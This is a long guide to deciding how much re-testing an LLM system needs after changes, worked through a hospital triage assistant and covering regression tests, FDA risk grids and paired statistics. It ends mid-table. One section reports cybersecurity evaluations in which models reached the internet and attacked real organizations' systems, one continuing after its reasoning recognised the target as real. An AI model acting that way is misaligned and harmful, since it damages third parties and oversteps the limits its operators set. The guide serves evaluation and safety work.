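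To test a template, an engineer can save the tokens it produces for a few standard conversations and check whether they differ after each change. *Knowledge Packs* recommends a similar comparison, after finding that preparing the system and user parts separately inserted duplicate markers for a Llama model and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. The engineer should also send requests that the system cannot answer without a tool and count how many produce a valid call.

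### Refreshing documents and replacing the search

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) can weaken a model's refusals even when the retrieved text is harmless. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without five paragraphs from English Wikipedia. An automatic judge rated 0.3% of Llama-3-8B's replies unsafe without retrieval and 9.2% with it. Eight of the eleven models became much less safe, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly changed.

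Harmful paragraphs account for only a small part of the increase. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe replies to 7.9% of questions when none of the five paragraphs contained a harmful answer, and to 31.5% when at least one did. Questions with no harmful paragraph made up 94.7% of the total, so they contributed about 7.5 of the 9.2 points (0.947 × 7.9).

An and colleagues found that some unsafe replies turned harmless information to a harmful use, while others added knowledge from the model's training, although the prompt had restricted it to the documents. They suspect that summarizing sources is too unlike the situations in which the models learned to refuse. Even one retrieved paragraph could change a model's behaviour. However, the runs with retrieval also used a different instruction from the runs without it, so the prompt may have caused some of the difference.

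A newer experiment suggests that the effect of harmless documents depends on the model. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five models on 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents containing the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. All five models gave the most unsafe replies when the answer was present and the fewest with random documents. Compared with no documents, same-topic documents left three models about as safe or safer, made Phi-4 slightly less safe, and made Qwen-2.5-7B clearly less safe. The models had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and each test ran once, so small differences may be noise. Operators can't assume from either study that their own model will stay safe, and need to test it with retrieval switched on.

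Indira Saravanan and Fraser also separated refusals on safety grounds from refusals for lack of information. Refusals for lack of information became more common when the documents didn't contain the answer, and adding a document that does can remove them. Llama-3.1-8B answered 4.3% of the harmful questions accurately with related documents, but 41.3% when one of the documents contained the answer. If a hospital adds a toxicology manual to its document store, an assistant that seemed to refuse questions about poisons on safety grounds may start to answer them.

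Refreshing the documents needs less testing than replacing the search, because a refresh affects only the questions for which a new or edited passage enters the top five or an old one drops out. The hospital can replay last month's messages through the search alone, list those whose five passages changed, and have a nurse read the new suggestions for that list. It should also ask the system some harmful questions on the subject of any new document.

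Replacing the embedding model, or splitting the documents into passages of a different length, can change which five passages the search returns for every question, even if the documents stay the same. The replay would probably flag most messages, so the whole test set has to run again. The hospital should first test the search separately, using questions for which staff have marked the correct passage. If the old search returned that passage in the top five for 95 of 100 questions and the new one does so for 88, the model no longer receives the evidence for at least seven questions, and changing the prompt will not restore it. Neither study measured how such a replacement affects safety. An and colleagues used one search method throughout, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser gave the documents directly to the models without a search.

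When a system searches the open web, its answers can change even if nobody edits the system. In July 2025, xAI acknowledged in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web because it had none. The search found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", and that ended up in the replies. xAI changed the prompts in response. Regularly running a fixed set of questions with web search switched on could reveal such changes.

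### Permissions that differ from the record

The model's input describes the tools and their limits, while the surrounding systems enforce the actual permissions, and these two versions of the tool policy can differ without anyone noticing.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a mismatch between a prompt and the actual network access. Anthropic was testing how well its models could attack simulated computer systems, in environments that a partner company, Irregular, provided. Anthropic's prompt stated that there was no internet access, but access was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic later reviewed, a model reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to real systems belonging to three organizations. The earliest incidents date from April.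 Anthropic found all three incidents in late July, in a review it began after a disclosure by OpenAI.

Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". This fairly describes how they began, but the models' behaviour also contributed. In the four runs that affected one of the organizations, the model's written reasoning eventually identified the target as real, yet the attack continued. The tests also ran without the safeguards used in Anthropic's released products, which the company says would have blocked the behaviour.

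Spot checks of the transcripts would have been a poor way to find this fault, because a reviewer who read 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of opening one of the six. Trying to connect to an outside address from the test machine takes seconds and gives a clear answer. Anthropic lists validating every internet path before the tests and monitoring the logs live among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

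According to its record, the triage assistant can read three kinds of patient data and write none. To test this, an engineer can log in with the assistant's account, try to change a medication list and confirm that the patient system rejects the attempt. The test should also run after updates to the patient system, because that system's administrators can widen the account's rights without changing the assistant. If the hospital widens the rights on purpose, the change may expand the assistant's intended use and require a regulator's review.

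### Changes that pass alone and fail together

Suppose the triage model's answers never exceed 100 tokens and the limit is 300. One engineer proposes a short reasoning step before each answer, which takes up to 180 tokens. The longest replies are then 280 tokens, and the test passes. Another engineer proposes lowering the limit to 150 to save computing time, which also passes because answers without reasoning still fit. With both changes, the longest reasoning reaches the limit before the model writes a label, and the nurse sees no suggestion. Complicated messages are the most likely to need long reasoning, so they would be the most likely to lose their suggestions.

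The same thing can happen when an operator changes the model. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), Phi-4 scored 78.92% with answers averaging about 379 tokens, so a 1,024-token limit would rarely have affected it. Phi-4-reasoning scored 72.23% with answers averaging about 6,066 tokens, and 53.48% under the 1,024-token limit. An operator who tested the limit only on the old model, and the new model only without the limit, would expect to lose about seven points but would lose about 25.

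Interactions between changes also contributed to the Claude Code complaints. Anthropic says the word-limit instruction hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". In the cybersecurity tests, the models were told in the prompt that they had no internet access. That would have been accurate on a closed network, but the network was open, and the prompt led the models to treat real systems as part of the simulation.

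One change can hide a fault in another. On 26 March 2026 Anthropic released a change to Claude Code that was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program cleared it again on every later turn, so the model continued to edit code with less and less record of why it had made earlier edits. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so it did not appear even when engineers tested public builds. They needed more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April. A more direct test would have been to resume an idle session and count the reasoning blocks in the next few requests, but it would have had to run with the display change both on and off.

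Gradual releases create combinations that nobody has tested. If an operator releases two changes, each to an independently chosen random half of its users, about a quarter get both. From 26 March to 7 April, some Claude Code users had both the lower default effort and the reasoning bug. Each change affected a different share of the traffic on a different schedule, so the complaints looked like a general decline with no single cause.

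An operator with ten pending changes can't test every combination, but it can test the exact combination it plans to release against the baseline. If that combination fails, the operator can retest it with each change removed in turn. If removing either of two changes restores the score, each may be harmless without the other, and the operator can release one while engineers work on the other.

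## Deciding how much re-testing a change needs

Once an operator knows what a release contains, someone has to decide which tests to run on it. The lightest option is to check that the installed files match the configuration record, and the heaviest is to validate the system again from the beginning. Four questions, asked in this order, sort most changes before anyone runs a test:

1. Does the change alter what the system is for or what it may do?
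2. Can it alter the system's outputs?
3. How severe is a wrong output, and who could catch it?
4. Would a failure show quickly, and can the operator undo the change?

If the system's purpose or permissions change, it needs new validation. If they stay the same and the outputs can't change, checking the files is enough. For everything else, the amount of testing depends on how severe a failure would be and how easily it could be detected and reversed. The operator should apply these criteria to the release as a whole, because changes that pass separately can fail when combined.

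### Purpose and permissions

The hospital's triage assistant suggests to a nurse how urgent a patient's message is, for nine clinics. A change alters the assistant's purpose if someone would have to rewrite that sentence, and its permissions if someone would have to rewrite the tools row of the record. The size of the edit is a poor guide to whether either has changed. Adding one line to the system prompt that asks the model to suggest a dose of painkiller gives the assistant a second purpose, while new weights may leave its purpose unchanged.

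The assistant's purpose can also widen without any edit to the software. If a tenth clinic joins and treats children, the assistant will be used for patients unlike any in its tests. Lenz points out that US quality rules tie verification after release to design changes, although a generative system's performance can drift without one. The hospital should therefore also check whether the purpose has changed when its patients or staff change.

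Removing a permission is less serious. An assistant that loses access to medication lists can't do anything new, but its suggestions will probably change, so the hospital moves on to the question about outputs.

Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, describes a non-binding October 2026 framework for AI agents in clinical work. Under the framework, clinicians adopting an agent first identify its task, intended use, patients and setting, then match the rigor of their review to the consequences of a failure.

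### Whether the outputs can change

Maintenance can change a model's outputs, although engineers usually expect it not to and are often right. In August 2025, a load-balancing change that looked like maintenance sent many more of Anthropic's requests to the wrong servers. The person classifying a change should assume it could alter the outputs unless they can give a reason why it can't.

Identical hashes are a good reason to re-test less. Another is that the change affects only a monthly usage report, compiled long after the nurse has seen the suggestion. Release notes that mention only speed are not enough, because speed optimizations often change the order of additions and therefore the rounding.

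The answer should also state which requests the change can affect. A new migraine protocol affects only the messages for which the search returns it, while a new kernel affects every message. This scope determines how many cases the test must cover.

### The FDA's two-axis grid

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper contains a grid for judging how much is at stake when a generative AI function is wrong. One axis is the function's activity, which has four stages in Innolitics' account:

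- information that does not direct the user, such as a score for cardiovascular risk;
- information that directs action, such as a pointed push to seek emergency care;
- action under a clinician's supervision;
- fully autonomous action.

The other axis is the consequence of relying on an incorrect output, from limited to severe. Advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low. Advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain, or on adjusting a long-acting insulin, ranks high even though the software only gives advice. Among functions that act alone, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below starting the orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke.

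The boundary between informing and directing is gradual. According to Hall Render, the FDA regards an output as more directive the more specific, personalized or action-oriented it is, even if it avoids words such as "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make the output less directive. A conversation can begin with general information and end in instructions, so the maker has to judge where realistic conversations lead.

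Nurses act on the triage assistant's labels, responding immediately to an "emergency". A wrong "routine" label on a message about a heart attack could be fatal. False emergencies also do harm. If the assistant labeled every message an emergency, it would never miss one, but nurses would soon ignore the label. Hall Render lists unnecessary care, strained resources, anxious patients and lost trust among the harms of sending too many people for urgent care.

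The chance of catching the error depends on who reads the output. Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA is considering whether functions for patients carry more risk than functions for professionals, and also mentions the difference between generalists and specialists. For some functions, such as laboratory tests, even a specialist may have no way to check the result. The hospital's nurses see the whole message and can overrule the label, which lowers the risk, but less so if they have come to trust the labels and read quickly. The FDA paper lists this tendency, known as automation bias, among the things benchmarks could test.

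The grid cannot sort changes by itself. Rounding the assistant's weights to 8 bits might make errors more frequent, but it would not move the assistant on the grid, since the assistant would be no more independent and a missed heart attack would be no less serious. Lenz compares the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, which considers the probability and severity of harm. In her reading, less human oversight makes harm from a wrong output more probable. Neither axis measures how often the outputs are wrong, so an operator has to estimate that separately for each change.

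### Criticism of the grid

Covington finds three gaps. The FDA doesn't help developers determine whether a function counts as a medical device. It says that evidence could scale with risk but doesn't say how much scrutiny to expect in each region of the grid. It also leaves unclear how the regions relate to the existing device classes, which run from Class I (low risk) to Class III (high risk). A developer whose function is in the riskiest corner therefore knows that it needs more evidence than a developer in the safest one, but not how much more.

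The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants objective criteria for placing a device on them, with worked examples from different fields of medicine. It argues that without these, manufacturers may describe similar devices differently and reviewers will have no common standard. It also warns that small differences in placement could bring large differences in burden, tempting manufacturers to design around the boundaries instead of the actual risk.

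Covington wants to know how the grid relates to the device classes, while the Chamber does not want the grid to become a separate classification system or automatically trigger a particular kind of review. The FDA could satisfy both by publishing the evidence it expects in each region of the grid and leaving the device classes to existing law.

The Chamber also objects to presuming that tools for patients are riskier. It contrasts a tool that gathers information for a future appointment with one that recommends changing a medicine immediately, and argues that risk depends on the path from output to clinical action, including any qualified reviewer along the way. That principle is sensible and suits sorting changes by how much re-testing they need, but it offers little reassurance when patients act on the output alone. The Chamber also has an interest in the outcome, since its members would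 have to produce the extra evidence.

Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) says that the FDA has proposed similar two-axis schemes for software before, and that the discussion paper's wider approach would almost certainly need new legislation. Operators can already use the grid to think about stakes, but they can't cite it as a standard they have met.

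### Detection and reversal

Suppose the nine clinics receive 400 messages a day, and an update causes one extra wrong label in every 1,000. If the hospital notices after a week, about three patients will have had a message mislabeled as a result. If it doesn't notice until an audit six months after the update, the number will be about 72.

The hospital's weekly alert would not shorten that time. Even if all those errors turned emergencies into "routine", the share of emergency suggestions might fall from 5.0% to 4.9%, well within the usual range of 3% to 8%. By contrast, a fault that left half the messages without a valid label would be obvious within the hour. The operator should therefore identify the failure it fears most and ask how anyone would notice it.

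Restoring an old container image takes minutes if the hospital has kept it. Rolling back may be impossible if a vendor has withdrawn the old model or another department has taken the old chips. Reversing a security patch brings back the vulnerability it fixed. Rolling back also prevents only further errors, so it can't undo the delay for a patient who has already waited two days with chest pain.

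The FDA is asking whether it could accept more uncertainty about whole products before authorization in return for stronger monitoring afterward. Innolitics, whose clients would save money, strongly favors this exchange because a study before launch measures only one version, frozen months earlier. Lenz writes that the FDA has suggested such an exchange before but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make it. For an individual change, monitoring can replace some testing when failures are easy to notice and reverse, but a rare missed emergency is hard to notice and hard to reverse.

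### Four tiers of re-testing

The answers lead to one of four tiers. They are a working convention, and no regulator prescribes them.

| Tier | When a change belongs here | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check only | It can't alter the purpose, permissions or outputs, as when the hospital copies the same container image to an identical spare server | Compares hashes and settings with the record |
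| Automated regression test | It can alter outputs, but software can recognize the serious errors, a person could catch those that slip through, the likely failures would show within days, and the operator can go back | Runs a fixed set of cases and lets software compare the results with the baseline |
| Regression test with expert review | It can alter outputs, and at least one of the conditions for relying on an automated test fails | Runs the cases and asks specialists to judge the answers that differ |
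| New validation | It alters the purpose, the users or the permissions | Writes new requirements and tests whether the system meets them in its intended use |

When two people disagree about which tier a change belongs in, the heavier tier should apply until they have more evidence. The operator can also move a change to a heavier tier after seeing the results.

The tiers describe how much testing a change needs, but not what the law requires. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA is considering options for changes that range from a note in the manufacturer's quality system to authorization before the change takes effect. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* describes similar categories of internal documentation, "focused review" and new submission. A change could need only an automated test and still require a filing, or need new validation without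 involving a regulator.

### Four changes to the triage assistant

| | 16-bit to 8-bit weights | Runtime patch | Refreshed clinical guidelines | Permission to book appointments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New purpose or permissions? | No | No | No, unless they cover a new subject | Yes |
| Can outputs change? | Yes, through a lasting rounding error | Yes, through new kernels or defaults | Yes, intentionally | Yes, and the system now acts |
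| Worst likely error, and who could catch it | Missed emergency; the nurse | Missed emergency; the nurse | Missed emergency; a nurse who knows the new advice | Urgent patient booked too late; perhaps nobody |
| Would it show quickly? | Probably not | Usually | Probably not | Not if the patient accepts the date |
| Can the hospital undo it? | Yes, while it keeps the old GPUs free | Yes, but the flaw returns | Yes, but the old advice returns | The permission, yes; the delay in care, no |
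| Tier | Regression test with expert review | Automated regression test | Regression test with expert review | New validation |

*8-bit weights.* Kaya disagrees with Chen and colleagues about the safety of 8-bit copies, and neither study tested a model near the size of the hospital's. Rounding the weights could push one kind of message, such as a vague description of chest discomfort, towards the wrong label each time. Software can count the labels that changed, but nurses have to judge whether the new ones are worse. At 8 bits the weights need 70 GB, so the hospital would probably also move from four GPUs to two. It should keep the other two free until the nurses have finished.

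Suppose the runtime patch closes a security hole. Runtime faults often cause errors that software can detect, such as an invalid label, a character from the wrong alphabet or a tool call that never happened. The hospital can also automatically check labels against messages that nurses have already sorted. Some explanations will differ in wording, which is normal. If more labels change than the hospital has agreed to accept, nurses review the changed labels.

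When guidelines change, an automated comparison can be misleading because some answers are supposed to change. If a new protocol moves a certain kind of headache from "routine" to "same-day reply", a test with the old answer key would count the correct label as an error. A clinician has to update the key for the affected messages and read the new suggestions, while software checks that the rest stayed the same. When the old advice is dangerous, the triage committee should publish the new protocol at once and complete the review afterward. Adding the first protocols on mental health crises, though, would require new validation, because nobody has validated the assistant on that subject.

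If the assistant starts booking appointments, a regression test has nothing to compare the bookings with, because the baseline contains none. The hospital would need to write new requirements for which slots the assistant may use, what it does when none is free, and whether a nurse confirms each booking. On the FDA's grid, the assistant would move from directing action to taking it, under supervision if a nurse confirms and autonomously if not. A wrong date can be a serious error, because a patient with chest pain who receives an appointment for next Thursday may conclude that the hospital considers the pain harmless.

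Hall Render notes that care coordination and workflow support may fall outside the FDA's authority over devices. Even if booking falls outside it, the hospital still has to check that the bookings are correct. It also has to regression-test the triage labels, because the new tool's description becomes part of the model's input.

### Who chooses the tier

The main objection to tiers is that the person who chooses one often gains from a quick release. An engineer with a deadline can find a reason why a change can't alter outputs, and may sincerely believe it. The Chamber's warning about designing around boundaries applies to these four tiers as much as to the FDA's grid. Regulators may not be able to check the choice of tier. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer who spoke to MedTech Dive, expects the FDA to rely heavily on companies for updates about their own devices. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist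 at NYU, told the same outlet that vendors should supply products that keep working well, but in her experience "that's not always happening."

It is difficult to hand the decision to outsiders because they know less about the change. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. If so, the company that knows the most about a change also has the most to gain from calling it small. The American Medical Association's framework bases accountability on each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm, so a vendor and a hospital can share it.

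The hospital can have the engineer propose a tier and write down the reason, then have a member of the triage committee, who isn't responsible for the release date, approve it. The committee can also re-test a sample of the changes that received only light testing. If five out of 100 such changes deserved expert review and the committee re-tests ten at random, it has about a 42% chance of picking at least one of the five. Finding none is therefore weak evidence that the tiers were right, and the committee would do better to concentrate on changes to the runtime, the prompt and the permissions.

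Teams can also bypass the tiers, deliberately or not, by splitting a large change into small ones. Five updates that each lower accuracy by 0.8 points would all pass a one-point margin, but together they would lower it by four points. Comparing each update with the last fully validated version shows the total drop.

### Testing everything the same way

If every change got the same re-testing, nobody would have to choose a tier. But if that re-testing were expert review, a hospital that makes 60 changes a year, each taking two weeks of a nurse's time, would need 120 weeks of work, more than two full-time nurses could do. Most of that work would go into changes that altered nothing important, while security patches waited for review.

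The uniform rule makes more sense for automated tests. Once the hospital has built one, running it overnight takes little effort, so the hospital can test every release except exact copies of what it has already tested. If an engineer wrongly believes a change can't alter outputs, the mistake then does less damage. The committee can also spend its time on the harder choice of whether to use software or nurses as judges.

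Some urgent patches can't wait until morning. The hospital can install these immediately and let nurses work without suggestions while the test runs, as they already do when the model is too slow. This would mean a slower day at the nine clinics.

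## Designing and running the regression test

A hospital that tests almost every release overnight should run the quickest checks first, so that a broken build fails within minutes, before a nurse spends a day reading its answers. The table lists five checks from quickest to slowest. Testing can normally stop after the paired behavioural test for a runtime patch, but 8-bit weights also need expert review.

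| Check | What the operator compares | What a pass justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Token-identical replay | The exact tokens of both builds' replies to the same inputs | Treating the builds as the same for those inputs, at the load tested |
| Output probabilities | The probability each build gives to the same fixed text | Going on to the behavioural test, and nothing more |
| Paired behavioural test | Whether each build answers the same case correctly | Claiming that the average loss is smaller than the margin, for the kinds of case in the test |
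| Expert review of changed cases | The answers that differ, read by specialists | Claiming that the new errors are no more dangerous than the ones they replaced |
| Shadow running | Answers to live traffic, hidden from users | Starting a limited release that the operator can reverse |

### Replay and output probabilities

To run a replay, an engineer saves a few hundred messages along with the old build's input and output tokens. The new build answers the same messages with greedy decoding, and software looks for the first token that differs. Saving the input tokens helps find the cause, because a changed chat template alters them before the model runs.

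Kaya ran unchanged 16-bit builds twice, and they passed such a replay. A busy server may not, because batch size affects rounding, so the hospital should replay at batch sizes of one and sixteen, the two ends of its permitted range. Even a harmless change to the rounding can make a replay fail, and Kaya's 8-bit copies failed on most replies. For the 8-bit change, a replay is mainly useful for measuring how consistent the old build's replies are.

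Comparing probabilities is a less strict test. The engineer takes a fixed set of replies, usually the old build's own, and computes the probability that each build gives to every token in them. This takes minutes and needs no judge. The usual summary is the average of −ln p, in nats, where p is a token's probability. Kaya's GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5-3B was 9.3 nats per token worse than the original, so its token probabilities were lower by a typical factor of about 11,000, and Kaya excluded the file as broken.

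This check can reject a broken build, but a small difference isn't enough to approve a build. Kaya's half-error version of Llama-3.2-3B differed from the original by only 0.005 nats per token, or half a percent in probability, yet its refusals had already shifted.

### Choosing the cases

A test supports claims only about the kinds of cases it contains. The hospital's main test set should be a random sample of recent messages, so that it reflects the assistant's intended use in its real proportions. But about 5% of messages are emergencies, so a sample of 2,600 would contain only about 130 emergencies, and perhaps a handful of messages from patients who write in Arabic. Severe cases and important subgroups therefore need separate test sets.

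Saberidokht's *From weeks to a day* describes a similar mixture at Airbnb. Engineers there sample cases in proportion to traffic, then add more from rare languages and input types, along with cases from past incidents. They run the set through the entire production path because components that had each passed their own tests still failed together. For example, a preprocessing step could cut off a field the model relied on.

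*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends freezing a compact suite of core workflows and past failures, and running it automatically whenever the model version, prompt template or search ranking changes, or the documents get a major update. The suite checks for new factual errors, weaker refusals, leaks of sensitive data and increased bias, but does not require the output text to be identical.

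The hospital should report each set separately. Suppose a third of its test cases are emergencies, and an update makes the assistant three points worse on those and no different elsewhere. The plain average falls by one point. If emergencies are 5% of real traffic, the average weighted to match that traffic falls by only 0.15 points. The weighted figure is the correct average, but it hides the serious loss on emergencies.

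Some test cases must stay hidden from the engineers who adjust the system. On a development set of 200 jailbreak prompts, Kaya's 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B showed a shift about as large as the one in Llama-3.2-3B, but in the opposite direction. On 400 fresh prompts, the Qwen shift shrank to 3.8 points and was no longer significant after correction. An engineer who rewrites a prompt until the system passes the test set can likewise get a result that doesn't hold on new cases. Public benchmarks can't serve as the hidden cases, because the model may have seen the questions in training. According to Innolitics, the FDA's discussion paper lists this contamination as a problem, along with scores near the maximum and unrepresentative questions.

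### Comparing builds in pairs

In a paired test, both builds answer the same n cases. Let b be the number of cases the old build got right and the new one got wrong, and c the number the new build got right and the old one got wrong. The loss of accuracy is (b − c)/n, because cases that both builds got right or both got wrong cancel out.

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the builds are equally good, the standard error of the difference is √(churn/n). Treating the two scores as independent gives √(2p(1 − p)/n) instead, where p is the accuracy. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) calculates that this is about 2.2 times too large at 50% accuracy and 10% churn. An unpaired test would then need five times as many cases to reach the same precision.

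Kübler and colleagues at Amazon use McNemar's test, introduced in 1947. If neither build is better, each changed result is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, so a tester can compute how often chance alone would produce so many losses. The team tried this on two Llama models with up to 25,282 benchmark questions. The last column gives the probability of a loss at least that large if the new build were no worse.

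| Model and change | Results that changed | Change in accuracy (points) | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, same build run again | 1.3% | +0.02 | 0.63 |
| 8 billion, moved from H100 to A100 chips | 2.7% | +0.14 | 0.92 |
| 8 billion, 8-bit floating point (FP8) | 8.7% | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8 billion, attention and its cache in 8 bits | 9.0% | −0.79 | 0.00002 |
| 70 billion, FP8 with dynamic scaling | 3.2% | −0.20 | 0.06 |
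| 70 billion, 8-bit weights and activations (w8a8) | 4.2% | −0.61 | 0.00001 |

The two 8-bit versions of the smaller model had nearly the same churn, but only one was worse. In the other, about as many answers improved as got worse. A 5% limit on churn would have excluded the harmless version and allowed the 70-billion-parameter build that lost 0.61 points. Churn is therefore not evidence of harm, but the hospital can use it to work out how many cases the test needs and how many changed answers its nurses will have to read.

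These results also partly fill the gap in the evidence on large models, since the hospital's model also has 70 billion parameters. But they cover only academic questions and instruction-following, so they can't show whether an 8-bit copy refuses the same requests or recognizes the same heart attacks. The 4-bit copy of the larger model lost 39 points, but Kübler and colleagues suspect a bug in the vLLM runtime, because a spot check in another runtime found a much smaller loss.

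An operator needs its own version of the table's top row, a *null comparison*, which runs the test on two builds that should be equally good, such as the old build against itself under normal load. If 2% of results change between two runs of the same build, 2% is the noise floor for any later comparison. A nearly lossless variant is also worth testing where one exists, which is why Kaya tested 8-bit copies before 4-bit ones. If a null comparison shows a clear loss, the test is probably at fault. For example, the judge may grade whichever build's output it reads second more harshly.

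The opposite control is a build that the engineers have damaged on purpose, perhaps by removing half of the triage protocols. If that build also passes, the cases are too easy or the scoring is too crude for the test to validate the real update.

### Setting the margin and the number of cases

McNemar's test can detect a loss, but a regression test for release has to show that any loss is small enough to accept. The non-inferiority margin sets that limit. It comes from drug trials, where researchers often can't give patients a placebo if an effective treatment exists, so they try to show that the new drug is not much worse than the old one. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016) is the American guidance for drugs and biologics. The European Medicines Agency is replacing its guideline on choosing the margin. Consultation on the draft, *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons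 in clinical trials* (2025), closed in May 2026.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a study of AI decision models, requires researchers to fix the margin before they see the data. It uses a margin of two points of accuracy and advises a smaller one where a wrong action is much worse than a human review. It notes that two points is the smallest margin its comparisons could demonstrate. An operator shouldn't choose a margin for that reason alone, because the size of the test set doesn't affect how many wrong labels patients can tolerate.

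The formula for the number of cases follows from the standard error, √(churn/n). The new build passes if the lower end of the 95% interval, which is 1.96 standard errors below the observed difference, stays above minus the margin. If the builds are truly equal, the observed difference will be no lower than −1.28 standard errors in nine tests out of ten. For a 90% chance of passing, the margin must therefore be at least 1.96 + 1.28 standard errors, which gives

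n ≈ (1.96 + 1.28)² × churn / margin².

With a two-point margin (0.02), 6% churn requires about 1,580 cases and 10% churn about 2,630. Halving the margin quadruples both numbers. The formula assumes no true difference between the builds, so a build that is one point worse, which is inside the margin, would pass the 2,630-case test only about 37% of the time at 10% churn.

In *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026) use the same relation in reverse to find the smallest loss that a test can reliably detect. With 10% churn and an 80% chance of detection, that loss is 8.9 points for 100 cases and 4.0 points for 500. In their trial of four models at 4 bits, the largest change was 3.2 points, so their 500 questions per benchmark could neither establish damage nor rule it out. They had not saved the result for each question, so they could not run a paired analysis. Rewording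 the prompt template moved scores on one benchmark by 2 to 10 points, so testers should settle on one template before they compare precisions.

Kübler and colleagues saved computing time by testing on fewer questions. They ran the original model ten times with slight randomness on 12,032 questions and dropped the 5,604 whose result never changed. The remaining questions still included 86% to 89% of the changed results in two real comparisons. The margin has to grow in proportion as the set shrinks, because the same number of lost answers is a larger share of a smaller set. The hospital should not drop emergency messages this way, since a fault may break a message that the old build always labels correctly.

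All of this belongs in a plan written before the test is run. Hall Render describes an approach in the FDA's discussion paper under which sponsors would specify the scope, methods, scoring rubrics, expert adjudicators and acceptance criteria in advance. Innolitics adds that the agency is asking the public how to set sample sizes, so an operator has no official number to copy. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) shows why the plan should come first. It tested a 4-bit recipe for non-inferiority on 542 programming tasks, with a margin of three points. The recipe passed easily at one model size, but at two others the adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 limit. Someone who chose the margin after seeing those results could have widened it slightly and reported a pass.

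### Repeated answers and automated judges

The triage assistant runs at temperature zero, so one answer per message is usually enough. An assistant that runs at a higher temperature needs several replies per message, and the score for each message is then the share of acceptable replies. Replies to the same message tend to succeed or fail together, so five replies to each of 500 messages carry less information than 2,500 independent cases. If the correlation between replies to the same message is 0.8, they carry about as much information as 2,500/(1 + 4 × 0.8), or 595, independent cases. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives a non-inferiority test for such clustered data. Messages from the same patient are also correlated, so ten of them carry less information than ten independent cases.

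Software can check the triage labels against an answer key, but a person or a language model has to read the explanations. Many teams use a second language model as a judge, and the judge needs testing too. To test it, people label a random sample of replies from both builds without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the operator compares their labels with the judge's.

Raw agreement with human labels can overstate how reliable a judge is. If most replies are harmless, two careless graders who nearly always answer "harmless" will agree most of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this and is calculated as (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement). In Kaya's study, the judge matched the human labels on 90% of Qwen3-4B's replies, but kappa was only 0.52, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 79% agreement. Kappa was below Kaya's minimum of 0.60 for two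 of the three models. For Qwen2.5-3B, the judge rated 21% of replies harmful, compared with 38% in the human labels.

An imperfect judge makes two builds look more alike than they are. Suppose it catches 70% of bad explanations and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If an update raises the true share of bad explanations from 10% to 13%, the share the judge flags rises from 11.5% to 13.45%. The measured loss is 1.95 points, which is within a two-point margin, but the true loss is three points. Dividing the measured loss by the difference between the judge's two rates, 0.70 − 0.05, gives the true loss, as long as the judge has the same error rates on both builds.

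*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) derives a corrected estimate of this kind, with confidence intervals. The software package in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) applies a correction to averages and paired differences. The package requires at least 50 items and can't yet combine the correction with repeated runs.

Saberidokht reports that the same judge also drifts by about 1% between runs on the same data, while the real differences between systems are often 1% to 3%. Airbnb stores every verdict and reuses it whenever the same output reappears, which removes the drift from comparisons. A stored verdict can still be wrong, and the error then recurs in every later test. Saberidokht's other safeguard, checking that the conclusion holds with a different judge, handles such errors better. According to Innolitics, the FDA paper would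 require a judge to be independent of both the sponsor and the model developer, even when the judge is a language model.

### The hospital's 8-bit copy

The hospital, plan, and results in this example are invented. Before anyone runs the 8-bit copy, the triage committee writes down two tests, and the copy has to pass both.

The main set has 2,630 random messages, and the test uses a two-point margin on correct labels. The set is large enough to allow for 10% churn, the highest Kaya saw at 8 bits. Two nurses choose the correct label for each message without seeing either build's suggestion, and a third settles disagreements.

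The other set contains only emergencies and has a margin of one point. The committee expects 2% churn, so the test needs about 2,100 cases, or three and a half months of emergencies at 20 a day. A loss of one point would mean 73 more mislabeled emergencies a year. The committee reluctantly accepts this because a nurse still reads every message and a half-point margin would need 8,400 emergencies, more than the nine clinics see in a year. The reviewing nurses can also block the release if the new errors share a clinical feature.

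The 16-bit build runs twice as a null comparison, and 1.6% of its results on the main set change, in roughly equal numbers each way. The probability check finds nothing unusual in the 8-bit copy. The paired tests then give these results:

| | Main set | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 2,630 | 2,100 |
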